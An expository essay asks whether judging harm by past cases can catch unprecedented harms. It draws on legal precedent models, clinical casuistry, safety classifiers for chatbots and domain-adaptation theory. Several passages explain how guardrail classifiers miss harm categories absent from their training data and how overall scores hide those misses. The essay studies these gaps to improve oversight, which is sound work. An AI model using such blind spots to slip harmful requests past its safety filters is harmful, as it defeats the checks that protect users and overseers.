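# Can judgments of harm based on past cases recognize harms without precedent?

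## What it means to judge harm by precedent

Judging harm by precedent means deciding whether something is harmful by comparing it with earlier cases that have already been judged. Judges do this when they cite old decisions, and hospital ethicists do so when they recall how colleagues handled a similar patient. Much of the software that screens messages for harmful content also works this way.

A company building such a filter for its chatbot might collect thousands of messages, label each one harmful or harmless, and train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) on the labels. Suppose all the harmful examples concern fraud, hate speech or violence, and a user politely asks for help setting up an online baccarat table and finding players for it. The message contains no threats or slurs, and the classifier has to label it after being trained only on messages about other subjects.

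Something close to this happened at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company that sells a guardrail model, a classifier that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs for harm. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a bank that noticed the guardrail had let through requests for help with gambling, a subject nobody had trained it on.

### One procedure in three fields

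In every setting, judging harm by precedent means that someone records past cases, an evaluator compares the new case with them, and the comparison determines the verdict. The evaluator is whoever or whatever gives the verdict, such as a judge, an engineer, a classifier, or a language model. A precedent is a past case with its facts and verdict, and an evaluator's case base is the set of precedents it draws on.

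Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States keep the fullest records. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a judgment typically has five parts: the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning, the ruling, and the result for the parties. If the facts of a later case are the same in all relevant respects, the court must follow the earlier ruling unless it has the power to overrule it. If the facts are only similar, the court treats the earlier decision as an analogy, which it weighs along with other reasons and may set aside.

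How much a precedent covers depends on how broadly one describes its facts. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ruling could cover only beverages, all articles for human use, or anything that can injure people if made carelessly. The narrowest reading would exclude a later case about a shampoo that burns the scalp, while the widest would include it.

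Ethicists call their version casuistry. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* describes it, a person facing a hard case recalls a relevantly similar one and how they responded to it, then applies the same reasoning. The past cases are mostly paradigm cases, whose right answers hardly anyone disputes. In the method described in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, the ethicist places the new case in a series of similar ones and judges it by how it resembles and differs from the paradigm. Suppose the paradigm is a competent adult whose doctors respect their refusal of a blood transfusion. A sixteen-year-old's refusal is a similar case, but the ethicist has to say how much the difference in age matters.

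In machine learning, labeled examples serve as precedents. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of a traditional safety classifier write a policy and collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under it. The classifier is not given the policy, so it has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) make the legal parallel explicit, saying that training a classifier on human labels already grounds its decisions in cases.

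The parallel is loose in two ways. A court's judgment contains reasons, but a classifier has to work out why a message counts as harmful from the pattern of labels alone. Courts also follow precedents partly because precedents are law, so a common-law court may have to follow a decision it believes is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of authority practical authority. But for an evaluator who wants to know whether something will hurt people, a past verdict is useful only so far as it is good evidence about the case at hand.

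Formal models of legal precedent, such as those in *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), represent a case as a set of factors, each favoring the plaintiff or the defendant. When such a model is applied to harm, a factor is a recorded fact that counts for or against a verdict of harm. In a suspicious email, for example, a request for money counts toward that verdict, while a long correspondence with the sender counts against it. A classifier trained on labeled text has no written list of factors. It learns to weight whichever features of the text correlated with the labels, and these may not match the factors a person would name.

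### Three degrees of novelty

Every new case differs from past ones, if only in its date, so "without precedent" has to mean more than "different". It can mean three largely unrelated things. For example, suppose a toy inspector has files on dolls, toy cars and building blocks, and the hazards she has recorded are sharp edges, parts small enough to choke a toddler, and poisonous coatings.

A known harm takes a new form when it appears in unfamiliar wording or an unfamiliar setting. Suppose a toy inspector has rejected dolls whose button eyes came off. She then tests a doll with a plastic gem glued to its shoe, and the gem comes off. She has never seen such a gem, but it is the same choking hazard.

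A new category is a harm whose factors appear in the case base but whose subject does not. For example, the inspector gets her first children's make-up set and has no past cases on cosmetics. But the lipstick contains lead, and she has rejected toy cars for lead in their paint. To reach the right verdict, she has to apply a factor from one kind of object to another.

A new factor is a fact that makes something harmful but that the case base has never recorded. Suppose the inspector receives a construction set for ten-year-olds that is held together by small, strong magnets. The edges are smooth, the coating is clean, and small parts are acceptable at that age. But a child who swallows two of the magnets can be seriously injured, because they attract each other through the walls of the gut and pinch the tissue between them. The files have no entry for magnetism. If the set were for toddlers,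 the inspector would rightly reject it, but only because of its small parts.

A case's degree of novelty depends on the case base it is compared with. In the baccarat example, if the fraud examples gave weight to luring people into losing money, then help with gambling is a new category for that classifier. But if the objection to gambling is that it is addictive, or illegal where the bank operates, and no training example's label depended on addiction or licensing, then the same message presents a new factor. Similarly, if a court files the snail in the ginger beer under "contaminated drinks", the shampoo case is a new category, but if it files the snail under "carelessly made products", the shampoo case is hardly new. A claim that judgment from precedent works (or fails) on unprecedented harms therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the degree of novelty and the case base.

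Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the cases an evaluator learned from and the cases it now meets. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a study of image classifiers, separates covariate shift, where the meaning of the inputs stays constant while other features change, from semantic shift, where new categories appear. This distinction roughly matches the one between new form and new category. Ming and colleagues similarly distinguish failures "novel in form" from failures "novel in content".

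Neither pair of terms has a separate place for the new factor. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) comes closest in its discussion of missing features. If a classifier's inputs leave out something the right answer depends on, some cases with different right answers will look the same, and more training data of the same kind will not distinguish them. Likewise, the inspector would not have learned anything about magnets from a thousand more inspections for sharp edges.

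### Foreseeing, recognizing and noticing

Arguments about precedent often confuse three tasks. Foreseeing a harm means saying what could go wrong before it happens, sometimes before the product exists, as when a designer asks what would happen if someone swallowed two magnets. Recognizing a harm means correctly judging a case in front of the evaluator, such as a particular toy or message. Noticing that no precedent applies is a judgment about the collection of past cases, and it does not settle whether the new thing is harmful.

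An evaluator can do any of these without the others. A guardrail model that makes no forecasts might still flag the first gambling request it receives. Engineers can foresee a hazard in general but overlook it in the product they are examining. The inspector can set aside an object because nothing in her files resembles it, without knowing whether it is dangerous. Most of what she sets aside this way may well be harmless. But nothing prompts her to set aside the magnet set, because it looks like an ordinary construction set.

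A judge who notices that precedent doesn't settle a case usually still has to decide it. Caputo (2026) writes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that when past decisions support several answers equally well, the judge chooses among them by considerations such as justice, policy or principle. So when a court reaches a good verdict on a new kind of harm, precedent may be only part of the reason, and the court's reasoning has to be examined to see how much the past cases contributed.

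### Counting mistakes

An evaluator can make a mistake by calling a harmful case harmless (a miss) or a harmless case harmful (a false alarm). The invented counts below are for a classifier that screens 1,000 messages, 50 of them harmful.

| Kind of message | Flagged as harmful | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, hate speech or violence | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Help with gambling | 0 | 10 (misses) | 10 |
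| Harmless | 20 (false alarms) | 930 | 950 |
| All messages | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The classifier gave the right verdict on 970 messages out of 1,000, or 97%. That sounds excellent, but a program that let everything through would score 95%. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, which ignores the harmless messages correctly let through. It combines two shares. The share of harmful cases caught, called recall, is 40 out of 50, or 0.80. The share of alarms that were right, called precision, is 40 out of 60, or about 0.67. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, here put on a scale from 0 to 100:

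F1 = 100 × (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 100 × (2 × 0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 73

Doubling the number of harmful cases caught, then dividing by that doubled figure plus the misses and false alarms, gives the same number, 80/110. This formula gives each miss and each false alarm equal weight. Whether that is sensible depends on the harm, since most people would consider missing a bomb threat worse than annoying one customer with a false alarm.

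An overall score can also hide a complete failure on one category. The classifier in the table caught none of the ten gambling requests, yet it still scores 73. On a test written before gambling came up, without those ten messages, it would score 80. Measuring how well a classifier handles a new category requires scoring that category separately.

The F1 score also depends on the mix of messages. With ten times as many harmless messages and the same rate of false alarms, there would be 200 false alarms, and the score would drop to about 28 even though the classifier was the same. This makes it risky to compare F1 scores from different test sets.

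So far the classifier has had to answer every time, but it can also be allowed to abstain, which means giving no verdict and passing the case to someone else. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for abstaining. In ambiguity rejection, the classifier cannot reliably tell the possible answers apart for cases like the one at hand. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike anything in the training data. Novelty rejection corresponds to noticing that no precedent applies. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats it as the proper response when an input belongs to a class outside the training set.

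When an evaluator can abstain, its F1 score means little without the share of cases it left to a person. Suppose the classifier in the table had abstained on the ten gambling requests and on 90 harmless messages that also looked unfamiliar. Its F1 score on the remaining 900 messages would be 80, with no misses. But a person would have to read the other 100 messages and judge the gambling requests with no precedent to help.

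### The connection to AI alignment

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act in line with what people ask for and value. Much of it is done by teaching with judged examples. People, or other models, rate a system's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Caputo compares such a system to a judge, because training data guides the system as precedent guides a judge, and both must act in situations whose facts nobody could predict. Some researchers would make the resemblance closer. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), for example, proposes that AI systems consult a store of judged cases.

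The trainers' examples cover situations someone thought of or had already come across. When a filter misses a request about baccarat, a customer may complain, and staff can add gambling to the training set. But an AI agent that sends payments or runs commands can do a kind of damage that its training examples don't cover, before anyone has had the chance to label an example of it.

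## What formal models say past cases settle

Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have built programs and logical models that reason from past cases. The logical models cover a narrower question than the one a judge faces, but they give exact answers. Given a list of precedents and a description of a new case, anyone can use such a model to work out whether the precedents require a verdict of "harmful", require "harmless", or allow either.

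### Describing a case by its factors

One of the first such programs was HYPO, which Kevin Ashley wrote for his doctorate under Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1987. It dealt with American trade secret disputes, in which a company complains that someone took a recipe or a design. HYPO held thirty cases and compared them along thirteen dimensions. A dimension is an aspect of a case that can favor one side more or less strongly. For example, the more outsiders a company has told about its secret, the weaker its complaint. HYPO produced arguments in three steps. It cited a precedent for one side, replied for the other by pointing out differences or citing a rival precedent, and then rebutted the reply.

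CATO, a later program for teaching law students, used factors that are either present or absent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists 26 of them, thirteen for each side. One favors the plaintiff if the defendant bribed an employee, and another favors the defendant if the plaintiff told outsiders the secret. The absence of a factor usually doesn't count for the other side, so if a company's failure to protect its secret matters, the list needs a separate factor for it.

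Someone has to decide which factors a case contains before comparing it with past cases, and a known harm in a new form causes difficulty at this step. Once the toy inspector has recognized the plastic gem as a small part, the gem and the button eye have the same description, so they get the same verdict. A new category makes even less difference because the description leaves out the subject, so a model of this kind treats a gambling request and a fraud alike if they have the same factors. The models can show what happens after the factors are identified, when listed factors appear in a new combination or when the list lacks the fact that matters.

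### How a precedent binds

The philosopher John Horty used such descriptions to define two models of when precedents bind a later court. The fullest treatment is Horty (2025), a book on precedent in the common law.

In the result model, a precedent forces its verdict on a new case if the new case has every factor that favored the verdict in the precedent and no opposing factor that was absent from the precedent. The new case is then at least as strong a case for that verdict. The model also works with dimensions, such as age and number of past offenses. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an evaluator who has judged a 30-year-old with five past offenses to be at high risk of reoffending. If youth and past offenses both count toward high risk, the evaluator must give the same verdict on a 24-year-old with ten past offenses.

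The reason model also uses the reason that the court gave, which may mention only some of the factors on the winning side. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, define it as follows. Suppose a court decided for one side because of a set of factors X, although a set of factors L favored the other side. The ruling shows that X outweighs L. It also shows that any larger set on the winning side outweighs any smaller set on the losing side:

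B < A whenever A includes all of X and L includes all of B

Here B < A means A outweighs B. A case base is inconsistent if it ranks the same two sets both ways, and a later court may not introduce an inconsistency with its ruling. The result model is the special case in which every court's reason consists of all the factors on the winning side.

### A worked example

Suppose an ethics board reviews psychology experiments. Its list has two factors for a verdict of harm, deception (d) and vulnerable participants (v), and one factor against it, informed consent (c). Consent and deception can occur together, since people can agree to take part in a study whose organizers warn that they will mislead them about something. The board has decided two cases:

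- Precedent 1 has the factors {d, v, c}. The board called the study harmful, for the reason {d, v}.
- Precedent 2 has the factors {d, c}. The board called the study harmless, for the reason {c}.

In Precedent 1, deception and vulnerability together rank above consent ({c} < {d, v}). This is compatible with Precedent 2, in which consent ranks above deception alone ({d} < {c}).

The board then receives a study like the one in Precedent 1 that also causes physical pain (p), another factor for harm on its list. The study's factors are {d, v, p, c}. The only reason for calling it harmless is {c}, and that ruling would mean {d, v, p} < {c}. But if consent outweighs all three factors, it also outweighs deception and vulnerability without the pain, so {d, v} < {c}, which contradicts Precedent 1. The board must therefore call the study harmful, although it has never seen this combination.

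Another study involves no deception, but its participants are vulnerable people who gave informed consent, so its factors are {v, c}. Calling it harmful would mean {c} < {v}, and calling it harmless would mean {v} < {c}. Neither ranking contradicts the precedents. Precedent 1 shows that vulnerability and deception together outweigh consent, but not whether vulnerability alone does. The case is therefore open, and either ruling by the board would set a new precedent.

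The result model and the reason model give the same results for both studies, because each of the board's reasons includes every factor on the winning side. If the board had instead given {v} alone as its reason in Precedent 1, that decision would have ranked vulnerability above consent, and the reason model would require a verdict of "harmful" for {v, c}. The result model doesn't use stated reasons, so it would still leave the case open.

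Leaving pain aside, the three factors d, v and c allow eight descriptions, and the board's two precedents settle half of them.

| Factors present | What the precedents require |
|---|---|
| c | Harmless |
| d, c | Harmless (Precedent 2) |
| d, v | Harmful |
| d, v, c | Harmful (Precedent 1) |
| None | Open |
| d | Open |
| v | Open |
| v, c | Open |

The precedents leave open whether a study that uses deception without consent is harmful, though most people would say it is. This is because deception was outweighed in the only precedent where it appeared without vulnerability, and lack of consent is not on the board's list of factors.

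### A harmful fact missing from the list

Suppose a study collects DNA from well-informed adults and publishes it under their names. The participants' relatives share much of that DNA, so the study reveals private information about people who never agreed to take part. Call this fact x, and suppose it makes the study harmful. The board decided all its past cases by what happened to participants, so its list has no factor for effects on anyone else.

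Of the factors on the board's list, the study has only consent, {c}. Consent decided Precedent 2, and the study has no listed factor for harm, so under that precedent the board must find it "harmless". The study even looks better than the one in Precedent 2, which involved deception, and the calculation gives the board no reason to hesitate.

If the board adds x to its list as a factor for harm, the description becomes {x, c}. Precedent 2 no longer settles the case, because that study didn't expose anyone's relatives. Precedent 1 doesn't settle it either, because this study involves neither deception nor vulnerable participants. The board may rank x and consent in either order, so the case is open.

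An evaluator can thus be left without a verdict when listed factors appear in a new combination, which is at least a reason to look more closely. If the case involves an unlisted factor, however, the evaluator can reach a definite verdict that is wrong.

A missing factor is dangerous when the listed factors make a case look clearly harmless. If the DNA study also deceived vulnerable people, the board would reject it anyway, just as the toy inspector would reject the magnet set if it were for toddlers. If the listed facts left the case open, someone would have to examine it and might think of the relatives. Adding x to each of the eight descriptions in the table gives two cases that look clearly harmless without it, {x, c} and {x, d, c}. Both become open once x is on the list. Recording a new factor can therefore remove a mistaken verdict of "harmless", but the precedents still don't supply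 the verdict of "harmful".

*Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* extends the result model to cases where an evaluator does not know the value of some listed dimension. The ethics board can use this idea to decide which questions to ask. If a study deceives vulnerable people and the board doesn't know whether they consented, it need not ask, because the verdict is "harmful" either way. If participants consented to deception and the board doesn't know whether they are vulnerable, it should find out, because the verdict depends on the answer. But the model can't prompt anyone to ask about factors that aren't on the list, and the board's list has none concerning relatives.

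One practical response is to let people extend the list of factors as they work. Researchers built the result model into a system that helps the Dutch national police identify fraudulent web shops. The system is designed to let analysts add new factors, but they still have to notice that one is missing.

New combinations can also produce wrong verdicts. Both of Horty's models assume that a factor favors the same side whatever else is present, and van Woerkom and colleagues warn that the result model can impose a wrong verdict when that assumption fails. For example, two drugs that each protect against blood clots can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient takes both. If a case base counts each drug as a factor against harm, a precedent in which one drug was harmless forces a verdict of "harmless" for the two together. The evaluator can fix this by listing the combination as a separate factor,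 but only if someone already knows about the interaction.

van Woerkom and colleagues ran into this problem with data on an imaginary benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. If the spouse was an in-patient, the hospital had to be nearby, and if the spouse was an out-patient, it had to be far away. Distance by itself therefore favored neither side. In a simplified version of the data, one refused claim was enough to force a refusal for every possible claim, including all those that met the conditions.

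### How much past cases cover

CATO's 26 factors allow 2^26 descriptions, or about 67 million, and a single precedent can settle only a tiny share of them. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade, Bench-Capon identifies three factors that favored the plaintiff, who won, and two that favored the defendant. Under the result model, the case settles any dispute that has the same three plaintiff factors, with or without any of the other ten, and no defendant factors beyond those two. That makes 2^10 × 2^2 = 4,096 descriptions, or one in 16,384 if every combination is possible, so a lawyer who wants to escape the precedent can nearly always find a difference.

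Bench-Capon argues that splitting each case into issues lets precedents settle far more cases. A trade-secret claim depends on several smaller questions, such as whether the information was valuable and whether its owner kept it secret. In his breakdown, no question depends on more than five factors or answers to other questions, so each has at most 2^5 = 32 combinations to settle. Some have far fewer. For example, whether a company took enough care with outsiders depends only on whether it told them the secret and whether it restricted what they could do with it. That gives four combinations, and one is impossible because a company can't restrict a disclosure it never made. Fewer than 150 precedents would settle every question, even under the result model, and an earlier prediction program had already used more than 180.

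Splitting a case also lets part of it apply to a quite different dispute. When the *Mason* court discussed how easily others could copy the recipe, it didn't mention that the drink was unique. Bench-Capon therefore reads the decision as ranking the plaintiff's security measures alone above the ease of copying. That ranking can settle the same question in a case about bribery, although *Mason* involved no bribery. Precedents could help with a new category in the same way, provided it raises questions that past cases have already answered.

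If later steps use only the answer to each smaller question, the method may miss the difference between a company that guarded its secret closely and one that barely did enough. Bench-Capon has criticized some models that work in levels for this, and Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) reply to him in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*. Bench-Capon also calls his own picture rather sanguine, because the law changes, collections of precedents contain biased or mistaken decisions, and many factors are matters of degree. The figure of 150 also assumes that the list of factors is complete, and each new factor doubles the number of combinations for any question it affects.

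Actual cases may resemble one another more closely than the possible cases in these calculations do. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested the result model on several datasets, treating each row as a precedent. They counted how many cases had a recorded outcome that no other case in the dataset forced, and how often the data forced the opposite outcome. The percentages below are based on those counts.

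| Dataset | Cases | Other cases force the recorded outcome | Other cases force the opposite outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a telephone company | 7,010 | 14% | 4% |
| University admissions | 500 | 82% | 9% |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 99.7% | 0% |
| Reoffending | 5,873 | 98.5% | 92% |

The mushroom data come close to the ideal, since 23 cases are enough to force the outcomes of all the others without contradiction. But coverage varies widely and depends on how researchers decide which outcome each feature favors. The first row comes from a method that weighs the features jointly. When the researchers instead considered each feature's correlation with the outcome separately, the share of telephone customers with a forced outcome rose from 14% to 82%, but the share with the opposite outcome forced rose to 41%.

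The reoffending data cover people scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program, and the outcome is whether each person reoffended within two years. The precedents force an outcome in nearly every case, but in most cases they force both outcomes, so they give no usable answer. Much of this conflict comes from a few unusual people. One 23-year-old man with eleven earlier offenses did not reoffend, and his case alone forces "will not reoffend" for 4,036 of the 5,873 cases. When the researchers simplified the data and replaced the real outcomes with verdicts from a short rule based on age and past offenses, the contradictions disappeared.

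One person's reoffending sets no precedent for anyone else, and neither does one person's lucky escape from a dangerous machine. A case base that records who happened to get hurt may therefore contain contradictions that a case base of considered verdicts would not.

Contradictions can also be a sign that the list of factors is incomplete. *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the program's own risk scores also looked inconsistent, and attributes this to information that the program used but the data lack. An ethics board could discover a gap in its own list if two studies with the same listed factors seemed to deserve different verdicts. But it would have to judge at least one of them by something outside the list, and the first DNA study would not create a contradiction if the board simply followed Precedent 2.

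None of these datasets tests how a model handles a new category, because each case is compared with precedents from the same collection. Gaps are common even without new categories. The master's thesis *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning* reports that the legal model leaves a significant number of cases undecided, and combines it with a conventional measure of similarity to fill those gaps.

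### Classifiers and precedents

Liu and colleagues prove an exact link between classifiers and sets of precedents, which both connect descriptions with verdicts. Their classifiers assign every possible set of factors to one side, the other side, or "undecided". The classifiers also satisfy two-way monotonicity, which means that adding factors for a verdict, or removing factors against it, never overturns that verdict. A set of precedents is consistent if and only if some classifier of this kind matches all its rulings.

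Usually more than one classifier fits the past cases. The ethics board's precedents leave four case descriptions undecided, and a classifier that must always give an answer has to decide those too. Eight ways of deciding them are consistent with the precedents and with the direction of every factor. Two such classifiers could agree on every case the board has decided and still disagree about vulnerable people who consent, and the board's records don't show which one is right.

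Van Woerkom and colleagues show that precedents alone give exactly one verdict on every input only if they are consistent and also complete, meaning that they force an outcome for every possible case. Sometimes no finite record can be complete, even when the factors are familiar, because a new case can have values outside those on record. In their example with age and past offenses, a new person could be a year older than anyone judged high-risk and have one more offense than anyone judged low-risk. The high-risk precedents don't settle this case because those people were all younger, and the low-risk precedents don't settle it because those people all had fewer offenses.

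Recent work brings these models closer to real courts, where precedents conflict. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) models legal case-based reasoning as a classifier with two outcomes and adds the date and court of each decision. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) describes a plaintiff who lost although another plaintiff had won with a weaker case. A third case can then fall under both precedents, which require opposite verdicts. The paper's logic formalizes the principle that the more recent decision of the higher court should prevail. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2026) adds the courts' reasons and intermediate conclusions. A doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, also called *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), applies extended versions of the result model to AI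 systems that learn from data.

One purpose of this research is to check whether a classifier's verdicts are consistent with precedent. Such a check could catch a harm classifier that fails to flag a message when a past case requires it to. It would not catch the error about the DNA study, because the listed factors require the verdict "harmless". A classifier that reads the full text of a proposal might flag the study because of the part about publishing DNA. A checker using the board's list would then report this correct verdict as a violation of precedent.

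### What binds and what is wise

One objection is that real judges work differently from these models. They consider what a rule is for, find differences between cases that nobody had listed, and sometimes overrule earlier decisions. Bench-Capon himself notes that courts may not follow the formal constraint in practice.

The modelers can reply that they describe what binds a court, not what it would be wise to decide. A model that always gave the wise answer would leave out a court's duty to follow some decisions it disagrees with. Caputo, quoting the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, treats that duty as the core of precedent. The models also leave room for judgment in open cases, where, as Liu and colleagues put it, the judge may develop the law in either direction.

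This defends the models well as accounts of law, but it is less useful to someone who screens for harm and has no duty to follow precedent. On the listed factors, the board's precedents do require the answer "harmless" for the DNA study, but the study still harms the participants' relatives. Courts have some protection against such mistakes because each side has a lawyer who looks for differences from the precedents. A lawyer for the relatives would point out that the earlier study exposed nobody outside it, and the judge could then refuse to apply Precedent 2. When a classifier screens a message by itself, nobody has a reason to look for the fact its training examples left out.

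## What statistics can guarantee about new cases

Developers usually estimate the error rate of a classifier that screens messages alone by holding back some labeled messages during training, running the finished classifier on them, and counting the mistakes. If it errs on 50 of 1,000 such messages, its true error rate is very likely between about 3.5% and 6.5%. As in an opinion poll, the held-back messages are a random sample, so their error rate should be close to the rate in the population they came from.

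The guarantee covers only that population. A poll of French voters doesn't predict a Brazilian election, however many people the pollster interviews. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from current users' email and then has to work for a new user. The new user may agree with the current users about what spam is, but receives a different mix of email.

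### Two kinds of shift

In the spam example, the inputs change but the boundary between harmful and harmless does not. This is called covariate shift, and under it any given message is as likely to be harmful in the new population as in the old. In the other kind of shift, that likelihood changes. For example, if a bank forbids its chatbot from helping with gambling, a message that was acceptable the day before can become a violation, even though people write the same way as before.

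A new category can involve covariate shift, just as a new form does, because a request for help with a baccarat table would have deserved the same verdict last year if anyone had sent it. But even if the line between harmful and harmless requests has not moved, the classifier's training examples cover only the parts of it near fraud, hate speech and violence.

A new factor can make the line between harmful and harmless appear to move when nobody has changed their mind. On the ethics board's list, the harmful DNA study looks no worse than past studies that were harmless. Someone who could see only the list would conclude that the standard had changed, because the new kind of input is visible only in the full proposals.

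### A bound on the error

Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on a new population. In words, the error on new cases is at most the error on old cases, plus a measure of distance between the two populations, plus the error of the best single rule for both. In symbols:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the classifier, S is the source of the old cases, T is the source of the new ones, and ε is an error rate. The classifier comes from some class of rules H, such as all rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a cutoff.

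The distance d depends on which rules are in H. For any two of those rules, we can compare how often they disagree about the old cases with how often they disagree about the new ones. If they disagree on 3% of old messages and 20% of new ones, the gap is 17 percentage points. The distance d is twice the largest gap for any pair of rules in H. We can estimate d from unlabeled messages because measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing which rule is right.

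The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on old and new cases that any single rule in H can achieve. If λ is large, no rule in H works well for both populations, so a classifier trained on one is unlikely to work well on the other.

The proof compares the classifier h with the best joint rule, h*. On a new case, h can err only if h* errs or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher on new cases than on old ones, and on old cases they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. If the error on old cases is 5%, ½ d is 4 percentage points and λ is 3 points, the error on new cases can't exceed 12%.

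Estimating the distance from m unlabeled cases per population adds another term to the bound, 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), where v measures how flexible the class of rules is and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. A rule that weighs nine features has v = 10. With 10,000 messages from each population and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 57 percentage points, and with a million messages from each it is still about 7. For a large neural network, this version of the bound is useful mainly for showing what the error depends on.

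### What unlabeled cases leave open

Developers can measure the first term of the bound on old labeled cases and estimate the second from unlabeled ones. But λ includes an error rate on new cases, which can't be measured without knowing the right verdicts for those cases. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), quantifying λ usually takes at least some labeled data from the new population.

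*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can do without this assumption. In its example, cases are numbered points on a line. The old cases sit at the odd points and are all harmless, while the new cases sit at the even points. Each available rule calls everything to the left of some cutoff harmful. The old and new cases alternate along the line, so the distance between the two populations is tiny. No point belongs to both, so no input changes its label, and the example counts as covariate shift.

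Suppose the even points are all harmful in one possible world and all harmless in another. An evaluator with labeled odd points and unlabeled even points receives the same data in both worlds. Whatever verdicts it gives on the even points, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More data of the same kind doesn't help. The paper also proves that if the populations are far apart, a small λ and an unmoving line aren't enough either.

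Without new labels, it can be impossible to tell how well even an existing classifier is doing. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same unlabeled data can be compatible with different error rates. Suppose 10% of a service's messages are harmful, and 80% of the harmful messages and 20% of the harmless ones contain a link. A classifier that flags every message with a link is wrong 20% of the time. Now suppose the share of messages with links rises from 26% to 50%. The error rate is still 20% if the only change is that more messages are harmful, but it is 44% if the only change is that harmless messages contain links more often. The share of messages with links is the same in both cases.

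Counting links can't distinguish between two possible explanations for their increase. Links may have become more popular, while a message with a link is as likely to be harmful as before. In that case, about 17% of messages are now harmful, and the classifier's error rate has risen to 36%. Or there may be more harmful messages, while harmful and harmless messages each contain links as often as before. Then half of all messages are harmful, and the error rate is still 20%.

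Garg and colleagues also built a practical estimator, which counts how often a classifier's confidence on new cases exceeds a threshold set on old ones. On standard tests, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They say it must still fail under some kinds of shift.

### How an average hides a new category

Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of familiar messages and 60% of messages in a new category, which makes up 2% of traffic.

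| Messages | Share of traffic | Error rate | Contribution to total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98% | 5% | 4.9 points |
| New category | 2% | 60% | 1.2 points |
| All | 100% | 6.1% | 6.1 points |

When the new category appears, the total error rate rises only from 5% to 6.1%. On a test of 1,000 messages, a change that small could easily be due to chance. If the classifier got every message in the new category wrong, the total error rate would still be only 6.9%.

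The bound can also hide failures on the new category. Since 98% of the traffic is unchanged, ½ d can't be more than 2 percentage points, so the two populations look close. If the target population is the new category alone, ½ d can be close to 1, because some rules in the class may pick out gambling requests almost perfectly. The bound then allows an error rate of 100%.

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study this problem for classifiers that may return several plausible labels when unsure. Such a classifier can include the right label often enough on average while repeatedly missing it for a rare class. They prove that without assumptions about how new cases differ from past ones, even unlimited unlabeled data can't prevent these misses without making the lists of labels needlessly long. They propose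 an audit in which people label some new cases from every class.

The audit doesn't have to be very large. By their formula, a system with ten classes needs 57 labeled examples of each class for a useful guarantee, with 95% confidence, that it will include the right label 90% of the time in every class. If a class makes up 2% of traffic, collecting 57 examples at random means labeling about 2,850 messages. But the auditor must already have the class on the list. If gambling requests are filed under "other", the audit can't provide a separate guarantee for them.

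### Harms that have never occurred

Sometimes the record contains no example of a harm, as when surgeons report that a new operation has had no serious complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995) recommend the rule of three, which they take from the statistician Hanley. Under this rule, if an event has not happened in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n.

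The rule gives the highest probability an event could plausibly have if it has never been observed. If the event has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So if a harm never appears in 1,000 past cases, the upper limit on its rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that handles a million messages a day would still handle about 3,000 harmful ones daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million cases without an incident.

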